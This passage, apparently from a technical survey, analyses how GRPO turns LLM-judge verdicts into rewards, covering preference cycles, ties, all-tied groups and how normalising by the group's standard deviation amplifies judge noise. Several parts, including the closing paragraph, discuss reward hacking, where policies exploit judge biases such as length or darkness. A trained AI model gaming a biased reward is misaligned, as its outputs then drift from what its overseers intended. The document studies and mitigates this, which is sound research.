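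Each completion's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which standard GRPO then normalises.

| Completion | Original wins | Advantage from win rate | Reward after removal | Advantage after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.83 | 4 | 1.63 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −0.91 | −2 | −0.82 |
| E | 1 | −0.91 | −3 | −1.22 |

Removing one verdict breaks both ties, but the result depends on the arbitrary placement of B before C when the two were level. If the method had placed C first, it would have had to discard two verdicts, including B's win over C.

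### Are cycles noise?

The method assumes that the completions have a true order and that cycles come mainly from random errors. Liu and colleagues tested it in simulations with 8 to 12 completions, where each verdict had a fixed chance of being wrong. On average, 85.2 per cent of the verdicts it removed were errors, compared with 20.1 per cent of all verdicts. With eight completions, the figure was 76.3 per cent, so about a quarter of the removed verdicts were correct. Because the simulations have a true order and random errors built in, they show that the method can find such errors, but not that these errors cause the cycles in real judgements. The method also did slightly better than plain win rates in training runs, but this does not establish the cause either.

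Cycles can also arise from real trade-offs. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity, and C, A, B for completeness. If the judge prefers whichever answer is better on more criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The judge has made no mistake and would return the same verdicts every time. Using win rates as rewards gives a sensible result here, since each answer wins once and all three advantages are zero. Topological Consensus Rewards has to break the cycle, and if it drops C's win over A, the advantages for A, B and C become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The policy then learns a strong preference that the verdicts do not support. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard valid preferences when contradictions are genuine.

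Position bias may also cause cycles. If a judge picks the first of two similar answers, and the code randomly orders each pair, three such answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal these verdicts as ties before any removal.

Repeating each comparison in a cycle, in both orders, can help distinguish noise from a real trade-off. Noise should make some of the verdicts change, while a real trade-off should produce the same cycle again. Wang and colleagues use repeated votes to resolve cycles. They settle the pairs with the largest majorities first and overrule any later verdict that would complete a cycle. If B beats C by 8 votes to 0, C beats E by 7 to 1 and E beats B by only 5 to 3, the method keeps the first two results and puts B ahead of E. In a real trade-off, all three votes might be 8 to 0, and there would be no basis for overruling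 one verdict instead of another. It would then be safer to treat the three completions as tied.

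## How ties arise and what they do to advantages

Two completions tie when they receive the same reward. Their advantages are then equal, so the update treats them alike. How often ties occur depends on the judge's format and on how the code turns verdicts into rewards.

### Where ties come from

A pointwise judge produces ties when it uses only a few of the available scores, which can happen even on a wide scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could score answers to chat prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave the same score to 66.5 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied on 16.1 per cent. Ties also arise when scores bunch near the top, as in Yu's comparison of formats, where about half of all pairs tied.

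When the judge checks a rubric item by item, adding up the points creates further ties. Four yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow only five possible totals, and two completions can reach the same total by meeting different criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that in groups of eight, 5.8 per cent of pairs had equal totals on medical prompts (about 1.6 of the 28 pairs) and 20.6 per cent on science prompts (about 5.8 pairs). These shares hardly changed between groups of 2 and groups of 32. Between 52 and 81 per cent of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, received the same verdict for every completion in a group and so did not help to separate them.

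Scoring on a finer scale reduces these ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with groups of eight completions. Fewer pairs tied when the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false, in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Checking all the criteria for a completion in one call, which is cheaper, increased ties in seven of the eight combinations.

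A pairwise judge can declare a draw if its instructions allow one. In the cycle tests by Liu and colleagues, about 8 per cent of comparisons were draws. Draws become more common if the judge compares each pair in both orders and the code records a draw whenever the verdicts disagree. Before Xu and colleagues trained their judge to ignore the order, this rule would have turned 31.1 per cent of its verdicts on difficult pairs into draws.

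Win rates can also tie without any draws, and this happens exactly when the verdicts contain a preference cycle. If there is no cycle, the completions form a strict order, so their win counts all differ, running from $N-1$ down to 0. Conversely, if the win counts all differ, they must be those same numbers, so the top completion beat all the others, the next beat all but the top one, and so on, which rules out a cycle. Discarding verdicts to remove cycles can break these ties, but two completions that drew with each other and had identical results against the rest can still tie.

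Listwise judging can produce ties if the judge assigns scores or tiers, but not if it gives a strict ranking. Even when ties are allowed, a judge may rarely declare them. In Yu's test, only 2.7 per cent of pairs tied under ranking.

### Lost information or a correct report

Two completions can tie because they are equally good or because the judge failed to record a real difference between them. Missed differences are worth recovering, perhaps with a finer scale or a direct comparison, but breaking a true tie only adds noise.

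There is good evidence that many answers with tied scores differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the same judge also compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Its scores tied on 59.8 per cent of these pairs, but its direct comparisons tied on only 3.9 per cent. On the 3,662 pairs where its scores tied and the reference scores did not, direct comparison was 78.5 per cent accurate. Accuracy ranged from 66.3 per cent where the reference scores were close to 94.1 per cent where they were far apart.

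The lower figure is probably the better guide for GRPO, because completions from one policy tend to be close in quality. Most of the answers in this test came from different models or system prompts, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison also lost its advantage in a stricter test, which compared all the pairs among four answers and accounted for the number of tokens. Pointwise scoring was better at selecting a good answer there.

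Yazdani and colleagues try to recover differences between completions that a rubric's scores hide, using only the verdicts the judge has already given. Their method estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good completions from bad ones, then finds the level of quality that best explains all of a completion's verdicts. A completion that meets a hard criterion and misses an easy one can receive a different reward from one that does the reverse, even if both criteria are worth the same number of points.

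In groups of eight, this reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8 to 3.6 per cent on medical prompts, but only from 20.6 to 19.1 per cent on science prompts. Most of the remaining science ties are probably between completions with identical verdicts on every criterion, which no method of combining the verdicts can separate. One base model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained this way than when trained with plain rubric points. For two others, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. The method also changes the spacing between completions that were not tied, so the first model's gain may not come from breaking ties.

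Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, with the stronger of their two judges, 0-to-10 ratings led to better policies than true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed with the reference verdicts less often. Scores that separate more completions may therefore improve training even when they are somewhat less accurate. However, several of the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the ratings were also more stable when the judge repeated them, which may account for some of the improvement.

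The opposite mistake is to break a true tie. Suppose all eight completions are correct and a judge marks each one right or wrong. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates how often independent errors would make such a group look mixed. The answer is 15 per cent of groups if the judge is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A single wrong verdict gives one correct completion an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven 0.38. (The paper's own figures are −2.47 and 0.35, because it divides by $N-1$ when calculating the standard deviation.)

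### Groups in which every completion ties

If all the completions in a group tie, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that omitting the division by the standard deviation does not change this, because every reward still equals the group mean.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the chance of such a group depends on how often the policy succeeds. If each of $N$ completions passes independently with probability $p$, they all receive the same reward with probability

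$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

The chance that all eight answers in a group pass or all fail is 0.8 per cent when the policy passes half the time, 43 per cent when it passes 90 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent when it passes 95 per cent of the time. At the 90 per cent pass rate, doubling the group to 16 reduces the chance to 19 per cent. These ties therefore tend to become more common as the policy improves on its training prompts. In training runs by Niu and colleagues, the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers fell below 40 per cent in the later stages.

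Tasks that the policy cannot yet do cause the same problem. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) collected 100 groups of eight attempts at simulated household tasks. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14.

Tied groups can also weaken the signal from the rest of the batch. If the loss is an average over all completions and 40 per cent of them have zero advantages, the average gradient is 60 per cent as large as it would be if those completions were left out. An optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, such as Adam, would largely offset a constant reduction, but the share of tied groups varies from step to step.

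The simplest remedy is to drop all-tied groups after judging. This avoids the dilution and saves the gradient computation, but leaves a smaller batch. Dynamic sampling, which the training method DAPO uses, keeps the batch full by replacing each dropped group with a new one, but this requires more completions and judge calls. Another method, GRESO, uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to decide which prompts to skip before sampling any completions. It saves the most work when it skips the right prompts, but Niu and colleagues warn that it may discard prompts the policy could still learn from.

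For agents that act over many steps, Zhai and Wang stop unpromising groups early. Their code stops a group after 10 of 30 steps if its sequences of actions are nearly identical. Among the 100 groups, this rule would have stopped 21, of which 17 ended in a complete tie. Across four training runs, the method reduced training time by 10.7 per cent. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, or slightly more than one task.

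Filtering is riskier when the rewards come from a noisy judge. Suppose the policy always answers a prompt correctly, but the judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of its answers. With eight completions per group, about 85 per cent of the groups tie, and the filter drops them. The other 15 per cent pass the filter only because the judge made a mistake, and dynamic sampling increases their share of the batch. A pointwise judge with a fine scale causes a different problem, because it rarely gives eight equally good completions exactly the same score, so the filter seldom removes them.

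### Three rules for a draw

When only some completions tie, the effect on advantages depends on how the code scores a tie. Suppose a group has four completions, with A the best, B and C equally good, and D the worst. The table shows their win rates under three scoring rules.

| Rule | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages in standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A draw counts as half a win | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
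| The judge must rank B and C, and does so at random | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| A draw counts as a loss | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 |

Half credit leaves B and C at the group's average, so the update neither promotes nor penalises them, whereas a forced choice promotes one and penalises the other. If the choice is random, these effects cancel on average over many groups but add noise to the updates. But a judge forced to choose between equal completions may decide by their position or length. If it consistently favoured the longer one, the policy would learn to write longer answers.

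Counting draws as losses makes both B and C less probable, although they are better than D and worse than A. This can happen by accident if the code uses the strict win indicator from *Pref-GRPO* with a judge that can declare draws. Counting draws as losses can also reverse the order of two completions. In a group of eight, a completion that draws all seven comparisons gets a reward of 0, while one that wins two and loses five gets 2/7. If draws earn half credit, the first gets 1/2 and the second still gets 2/7.

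Some methods apply half credit for draws in another form. Liu and colleagues subtract losses from wins and count a draw as zero. For a completion with $w$ wins, $l$ losses and $d$ draws, $w + d/2$ equals $(w - l + N - 1)/2$, so the two rules differ only by a shift and a change of scale, both of which standard GRPO removes.

Groupwise Ranking Reward, the method in *Prioritizing the Best*, applies half credit to tiers. If the judge ranks $K$ completions, completion $i$ receives the raw score

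$$\tilde s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1},$$

where $b_i$ is the number of completions in lower tiers and $c_i$ is the number of others in the same tier. For B in the example, one completion ranks lower and one is tied, so its score is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The code then subtracts the average score, which is always 1/2, and the four bonuses are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. If all the completions share one tier, every bonus is zero.

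The paper keeps ties to avoid adding artificial noise when the judge considers several solutions equally rigorous. It also tested three other ways of turning tiers into scores, including evenly spaced rewards for successive tiers. Across the four versions, 53.2 to 54.7 per cent of answers were both correct and consistent with their reasoning, and half credit did best. The spread is small, so the choice among reasonable conversions seems to matter little.

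### Ranking answers that are all correct

A designer can ask a judge to separate the completions in an all-tied group instead of discarding the group. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds rubric scores to a reward for the final answer. The rubric scores created reward differences in 32 to 42 per cent of the groups whose original rewards were all tied. The effect was strongest when every answer was wrong, with the number of all-tied groups falling by 54 to 61 per cent. These figures include any difference in reward, so they do not measure how often the rubric scores ranked the better attempt first.

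Groupwise Ranking Reward adds a ranking bonus between −0.5 and 0.5 to the verifier's reward, while RLRR, the method of Niu and colleagues, adds one between 0 and 0.1. The table shows the advantages of the best- and worst-ranked correct answers in a group of eight with no tied ranks, before RLRR limits any advantages.

| Correct answers | Verifier alone | RLRR, best and worst | Groupwise Ranking Reward, best and worst |
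|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.01 and 0.97 | 1.77 and 0.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.47 and 0.23 | 1.38 and −0.83 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.00 | 1.12 and −1.58 | 1.53 and −1.53 |

When half the answers are correct, RLRR's ranking only slightly adjusts the advantages set by the verifier's rewards. When all are correct, the verifier's rewards cancel, so the update depends only on the ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full size. In a group of eight, the gap in advantage between the best and worst correct answers is 0.24 when seven are correct and 2.70 when all eight are. The ranking therefore has about eleven times as much influence when all eight are correct, though it may be no more reliable.

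Reducing the bonus does not solve this, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any change of scale. Dr. GRPO omits that division, so it would keep the effect small. With RLRR's usual bonuses, Dr. GRPO's advantages for an all-correct group would range from −0.06 to 0.04.

After the division, RLRR keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and an incorrect answer's from rising above 0.001. In an all-correct group, the advantages then no longer add up to zero, so the update reinforces the better-ranked answers with almost no direct penalty on the rest. In an all-wrong group, the update moves the policy away from the worst-ranked answers but barely reinforces the best-ranked one.

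The limits do not correct the ranking itself. RLRR sorts correct answers into length bands before it uses its ranking model, so the policy may mainly learn to be brief from an all-correct group. When Niu and colleagues removed the length rule, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks barely changed, from 47.1 to 47.2 per cent, and answers became about 5 per cent longer. Removing the rule that correct answers rank above incorrect ones reduced accuracy to 45.7 per cent.

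As another safeguard for reward-model scores, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) normalises the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately and keeps each set within fixed bounds, so that the scores refine the verifier's verdict without overriding it. In the paper's tests, the reward model's raw scores placed a correct answer above an incorrect one 92 per cent of the time in the median mixed group, but less than 70 per cent of the time in roughly a fifth of mixed groups. The bounds protect the policy from these errors. In an all-correct group, however, dividing by the standard deviation would still enlarge any differences that remain within the bounds.

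## How group normalisation changes judge noise

When every answer in a group is correct, dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can turn a small ranking bonus or judge noise into full-sized advantages. How much this matters depends on the judging format, because some formats give equally good completions nearly equal rewards, while others force larger differences between their rewards.

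### Signal and noise within one group

The error model for listwise scores, $r_i = q_i + c + e_i$, works for any judge. Subtracting the group mean removes the shared error $c$ but leaves the differences in true quality, $q_i$, and the individual errors, $e_i$. Suppose for now that these errors are pure judge noise, independent of quality, with the same standard deviation $\tau$ for every completion. Standard GRPO divides what remains by $\sigma$:

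$$A_i = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma} + \frac{e_i - \bar e}{\sigma}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ scales signal and judge noise by the same factor, so their ratio within the group stays the same. If true quality has variance $v$ within the group and judge noise has variance $\tau^2$, then $\sigma^2$ is roughly $v + \tau^2$, and real differences account for a share $v/(v+\tau^2)$ of the variance both before and after the division. Any division that amplifies the noise therefore amplifies the signal too. The division does change how much the group counts relative to the other groups in the batch.

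### The same weight for every group

Suppose eight equally good completions score 0.88, 0.87, 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.02, all of it noise. Standard GRPO gives them advantages of 1.5, 1, 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.5.

In a second group, the completions really differ, and the same judge gives them 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.20, so judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 makes up only 1 per cent of the variance. Each score is ten times as far from its group's mean as in the first group, so standard GRPO returns the same eight advantages. Dr. GRPO gives the top completion an advantage of 0.03 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

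In a batch split equally between these two kinds of group, real differences contribute about 50 times as much variance to Dr. GRPO's advantages as noise does. In standard GRPO, the two contributions are about equal.

Random noise pushes the policy in a different direction each time, so much of it cancels over many steps. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, shows that if independent updates average zero, the expected squared distance from the starting point after $T$ steps is $\eta^2 T u$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u$ is the average squared size of an update. The typical distance grows with $\sqrt{T}$, while a consistent signal moves the policy in proportion to $T$. In plain gradient descent, stretching the spread of advantages from 0.02 to 1 multiplies $u$ by 2,500. An optimiser such as Adam offsets changes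 in overall size, so in practice how much each group contributes relative to the others matters more.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also stop noise from cancelling out. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and every prediction in a group was scored against the same random outcome.

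Suppose the event happens 80 per cent of the time and the predictions in a group lie close to 0.80. Raising a prediction by 0.01 gains about 0.0125 when the event happens and loses about 0.05 when it doesn't. Since 0.8 × 0.0125 equals 0.2 × 0.05, the average update is zero. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, but the gain comes four times as often, so the updates keep raising the prediction towards certainty.

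Bereket and Leskovec's experiments matched this account. On synthetic data, standard GRPO drove predictions to the most extreme values available. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. For a 4-billion-parameter model predicting the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, measured as the share of predictions on the right side of 50 per cent, barely differed.

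A listwise judge can produce the same pattern. For example, a group might contain four confident answers and four careful ones. In 80 per cent of calls, the judge misses an error in the confident answers and scores them 0.05 higher than the careful ones. In the other 20 per cent, it catches the error and scores them 0.30 lower. The confident answers score 0.02 lower on average, so Dr. GRPO discourages them. Standard GRPO promotes them because it gives them an advantage of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, which averages 0.6.

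### Why rankings have a fixed spread

In a strict ranking, the rewards are 0, $1/(N-1)$, $2/(N-1)$ and so on up to 1. The whole numbers from 0 to $N-1$ have a variance of $(N^2-1)/12$. Dividing by $(N-1)^2$ gives the variance of the rewards:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N+1}{12(N-1)}.$$

For a group of eight, the variance is 9/84, or 0.107, and the standard deviation is 0.327. The mean is 0.5, so the top completion's advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.327, or 1.53.

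The formula does not include the quality of the completions, so omitting the division by the group's standard deviation does not help when the completions are equally good. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would give the top completion an advantage of 0.50 in every group. This amounts to standard GRPO with a learning rate about a third as large.

Win rates behave differently when the judge cannot tell the completions apart. If it decides each of the 28 pairs by an independent coin flip, a completion's number of wins follows a binomial distribution with seven trials and a variance of 7/4. Dividing by $7^2$ gives a win-rate variance of 1/28, or 0.036, and a standard deviation of 0.189. The group's mean win rate is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner, so 0.189 is also the typical spread within the group.

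Coin flips produce contradictory verdicts, which pull the win rates together, so the spread is smaller than in a strict ranking. Without division by the group's standard deviation, a group of eight equal completions therefore has 58 per cent of the weight of a clearly ordered group. The general ratio is $\sqrt{3/(N+1)}$, which gives 42 per cent for a group of 16. Standard GRPO rescales each group to a spread of 1, which removes this damping.

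Averaging several rankings restores some damping of a listwise judge's noise. If the completions are equally good and the rankings are independent, averaging $M$ of them reduces the spread to $0.327/\sqrt{M}$. Three rankings reduce it to 0.189, the same spread that 28 coin-flip comparisons give. A clearly ordered group keeps its spread of 0.327 because its rankings agree.

| How the code makes rewards | Spread, eight equal completions | Spread, clear differences | Weight of the equal group without division |
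|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores from the example | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| One strict ranking | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Average of 4 shuffled rankings | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of 16 shuffled rankings | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The last column gives the equal group's spread as a fraction of the clearly ordered group's. With the division, the weight is 1 in every row.

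The code has to shuffle the completions before each call. Otherwise, a judge that ranks close completions by position would return the same order every time, and averaging the calls would not reduce the spread.

Even under standard GRPO, averaging rankings helps when a group contains some real differences in quality. If quality accounts for half the variance in a single ranking, it accounts for 80 per cent in the average of four. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives the group full weight, but more of that weight reflects quality.

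In pairwise judging, the effect of repeated votes on noise depends on how the code combines them. When two completions are equally good, the majority of five votes is as random as a single vote, so majority voting leaves the spread at 0.189. If the code instead uses the share of votes each completion wins, five votes per pair reduce the spread to 0.085.

### Evidence on the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse the division with a similar model of true quality plus noise. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when rewards are noisy and tightly clustered. To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chat prompts with groups of eight responses, using a reward model that outputs one number for each response. One version of the reward measured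 quality alone. The other two multiplied quality by how much a response differed from the rest of its group, in wording or in meaning.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without division (%) | ArenaHard creative writing, with and without division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 and 52.6 | 61.1 and 68.1 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 and 53.8 | 65.3 and 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 and 55.2 | 69.7 and 68.8 |

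Omitting the division raised five of the six win rates. The sixth fell, but by well within its margin of error of three to four points. Under all three rewards, the models trained without the division also gave more varied answers. The standard GRPO baseline already averaged the loss over tokens, so these runs isolate the division better than the original Dr. GRPO experiments, which also removed the length term. However, they don't separate the effect of changing the balance between groups from the effect of changing the overall size of the advantages.

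The reward model is a fixed network that always gives the same text the same score, so it has no judge noise in the strict sense. Its errors can still act like noise in training if they vary unpredictably from one completion to the next. The result therefore supports the analysis but does not test a language-model judge whose verdicts change when it judges the same text again.

On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise, but the narrow range of possible standard deviations may also explain it. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of 1.5 at most, compared with a factor of ten in the example with judge scores.

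*RAGEN-2* proves a lower bound on the noise in the update. Let $V$ be the total variance of rewards for one prompt, including the noise variance $\tau^2$. With standard GRPO, the variance of the estimated gradient is at least

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{V}\cdot S,$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the completions' probabilities respond to changes in the policy's parameters. (The proof uses the true mean and standard deviation of rewards, whereas real training estimates them from the group.) The paper describes this floor as growing in proportion to $1/V$, which sounds as if noise could grow without limit. But $V$ includes $\tau^2$, so the ratio $\tau^2/V$ never exceeds 1. It is 1 for the eight equal completions and 0.01 for the eight that really differ. Without the division, the floor is $\tau^2 S/N$ for both groups.

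A second result in the paper caps the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient at $\sqrt{N}\sqrt{V}/\tau$. For equal completions, $V$ equals $\tau^2$, so the cap is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, even though there is no signal. The cap is loose because $V$ includes noise, and noise with a mean of zero adds nothing to the expected gradient. The same proof therefore works with the variance of true quality, $v$, in place of $V$, which lowers the cap to zero in this case. A wide spread of rewards is necessary for a strong signal but does not guarantee one.

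### The "illusory advantage"

*Pref-GRPO* uses the term illusory advantage for the large advantages that standard GRPO gives to images with nearly identical scores. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, however tightly the scores cluster, because the gaps between scores shrink along with their standard deviation $\sigma$. *Pref-GRPO* treats these gaps as fixed when it factors $1/\sigma$ out of the gradient, and so concludes that the update grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. A tight cluster instead gets a normal-sized update, which the small differences in score may not justify.

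Replacing scores with win rates does not remove the illusory advantage. If the judge ranks eight equally good images in a strict order, the top image gets an advantage of 1.53, compared with 1.50 for the top completion in the pointwise example. Win rates enlarge small differences before the advantage formula does. Contradictory verdicts would bring the win rates closer together, but *Pref-GRPO* cancels this damping by dividing the differences by the standard deviation of the win rates.

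The paper's evidence suggests bias more than noise. Of its two pointwise reward models, HPSv2 had a smaller spread of scores within groups than UnifiedReward, and training exploited it sooner, with image quality collapsing at around step 160. The paper interprets this as a sign of greater amplification, but the two models also reward different faults. A small, consistent bias would push images steadily towards oversaturated colours or darkness, but independent noise would not. If a reward model adds 0.001 to the scores of the darker half of eight otherwise equal images, standard GRPO gives the dark ones an advantage of 1 and the others −1 in every such group.

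Win rates may still help for two other reasons. The pairwise judge may not share the pointwise model's bias towards dark images. Evenly spaced win rates also limit an outlier's advantage. An image that scores slightly above seven tied ones gets an advantage of 2.65 from its score but at most 1.53 in a strict ranking. This second reason could also apply to win rates computed from pointwise scores, which reduced the drift towards dark images too.

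*Pref-GRPO* tests the effect of random noise by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent during training. The score on the paper's own benchmark fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still above the 63.6 of the best policy trained on pointwise scores. The test is fairly mild, because if the original verdicts form a strict order, that order still accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance in win rates after the reversals. Real judges make more of their mistakes on close pairs, and reversing a verdict at random adds no noise if it was already equally likely to go either way.

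### Changes to the advantage formula

Several changes to the formula reduce the weight of noise-dominated groups. The table shows the top completion's advantage under each change for a batch made up equally of the two pointwise groups described earlier. The last column is for a batch in which the judge strictly ranks every group of eight.

| Formula | Equal completions, spread 0.02 | Real differences, spread 0.20 | Strict ranking |
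|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| No division | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Floor of 0.05 under $\sigma$ | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Batch-level scaling | 0.21 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| Filtering by spread | group dropped | 1.50 | 1.53 if kept |
| Noise-aware weight | 0 | 1.49 | needs repeated rankings |

Omitting the division by the group's standard deviation is the simplest change and has the most evidence behind it, but it can also do harm. *RAGEN-2* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FrozenLake, a navigation game, and reported a success rate of 70.9 per cent with standard GRPO and 23.2 per cent with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. On the other three tasks, the two methods finished within a point of each other. FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal. When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it, so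 Dr. GRPO may have learned too little from rare successes. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats length, which could also have contributed.

A floor replaces $\sigma$ with a fixed minimum whenever the group's spread is smaller than that minimum. A designer could set the floor at two or three times the noise measured by scoring the same completions repeatedly. Implementations usually add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant such as 0.000001 has almost no effect on a spread of 0.02.

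Batch-level scaling divides every group's centred rewards by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. It keeps the same relative weighting between groups as Dr. GRPO, but the size of the update no longer depends on whether the judge scores up to 1 or up to 10. The protection against noise weakens if noise dominates most groups late in training, because the batch's standard deviation then shrinks to the level of the noise. Neither Li, Zhang and colleagues nor *RAGEN-2* tests a floor or batch-level scaling, so the case for either rests on this arithmetic.

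Filtering drops groups whose rewards vary little, even if those rewards are not tied. *RAGEN-2* ranks the groups in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest until their variances add up to 90 per cent of the batch's total. With standard GRPO, this raised success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent. Scores rose by one to two points on two mathematics tasks and fell by three on FrozenLake. In a separate test on Sokoban, the policy reached 21.1 per cent when trained on the quarter of groups with the highest variance, compared with 11.0 per cent when trained on the quarter with the lowest.

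Dropping a group also removes its share of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the paper's measurements, this penalty and a related term that encourages varied output stay about the same size whatever the group's reward variance. If the code only shrinks a group's advantages instead of dropping the group, those terms dominate its remaining update.

The filter works best when groups differ greatly in variance. The paper proposes checking this in advance by dividing the standard deviation of the groups' variances by their mean. This ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in one where it lowered the success rate by five points. Three settings are too few to establish a threshold. Strict rankings give every group the same variance, so the ratio is always zero and the filter would choose groups arbitrarily.

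Noise in the rewards also weakens the filter. When Wang, Gui and colleagues made moves in FrozenLake increasingly random, filtering kept its advantage up to 50 per cent randomness but had lost it at 80 to 100 per cent randomness. The rewards in all these tests came from the environment, but a judge that is noisier on some prompts than on others would pose a similar problem, because its noisiest groups could pass the filter.

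Noise-aware reweighting tries to estimate how much of a group's spread is real. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, do this for rewards of 0 or 1, assuming that each is wrong with probability $p$. If a fraction $\bar r$ of a group passes, the estimated true pass rate is

$$t = \frac{\bar r - p}{1 - 2p},$$

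limited to the range from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the group's standard GRPO advantages by

$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}},$$

the weight that brings them closest, in expected squared error, to the advantages that error-free rewards would give. With $p$ at 0.10 and a group of eight, the weight is 0.80 when four completions pass and 0.42 when only one does. That single pass then gets an advantage of 1.11 instead of 2.65. If $p$ is 0.15, the group gets no weight at all, because one pass in eight is fewer than the errors alone would be expected to produce.

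When Shen and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of rewards on mathematics problems, standard GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, while the reweighted version kept learning. They did not run Dr. GRPO in this test, so the results do not show whether omitting the division would have been enough to keep the model learning. Without added noise, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model was 51.5 per cent with standard GRPO, 53.5 with Dr. GRPO and 56.0 with reweighting. The Dr. GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper, and the other two are averages over each method's three best checkpoints.

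The same calculation extends to judge scores, where the best weight is the correlation between observed and true advantages, $\sqrt{v/(v+\tau^2)}$. A designer can estimate it by comparing the spread of scores within the group with the spread when the judge scores the same response repeatedly. A single strict ranking can't provide this estimate because its ranks always have the same spread, so the judge would have to rank the group several times.

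None of these changes removes judge bias. Each multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number, or drops the group, so a padded answer that the judge wrongly ranks first stays first. Both filtering and omitting the division can increase the influence of bias. If a judge favours long answers, its scores vary most in groups where lengths vary most, and these two changes give those groups more weight.

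Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's errors can still do harm without the division. They trained policies with Dr. GRPO against a small reward model and used a stronger model as a proxy for true quality. On a benchmark of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written answers fell from 37.8 per cent before reinforcement learning to 26.9 per cent afterwards, and a 3-billion-parameter policy's fell from 47.9 to 42.3 per cent. On a summarisation task, all four policies improved despite the reward model's errors.

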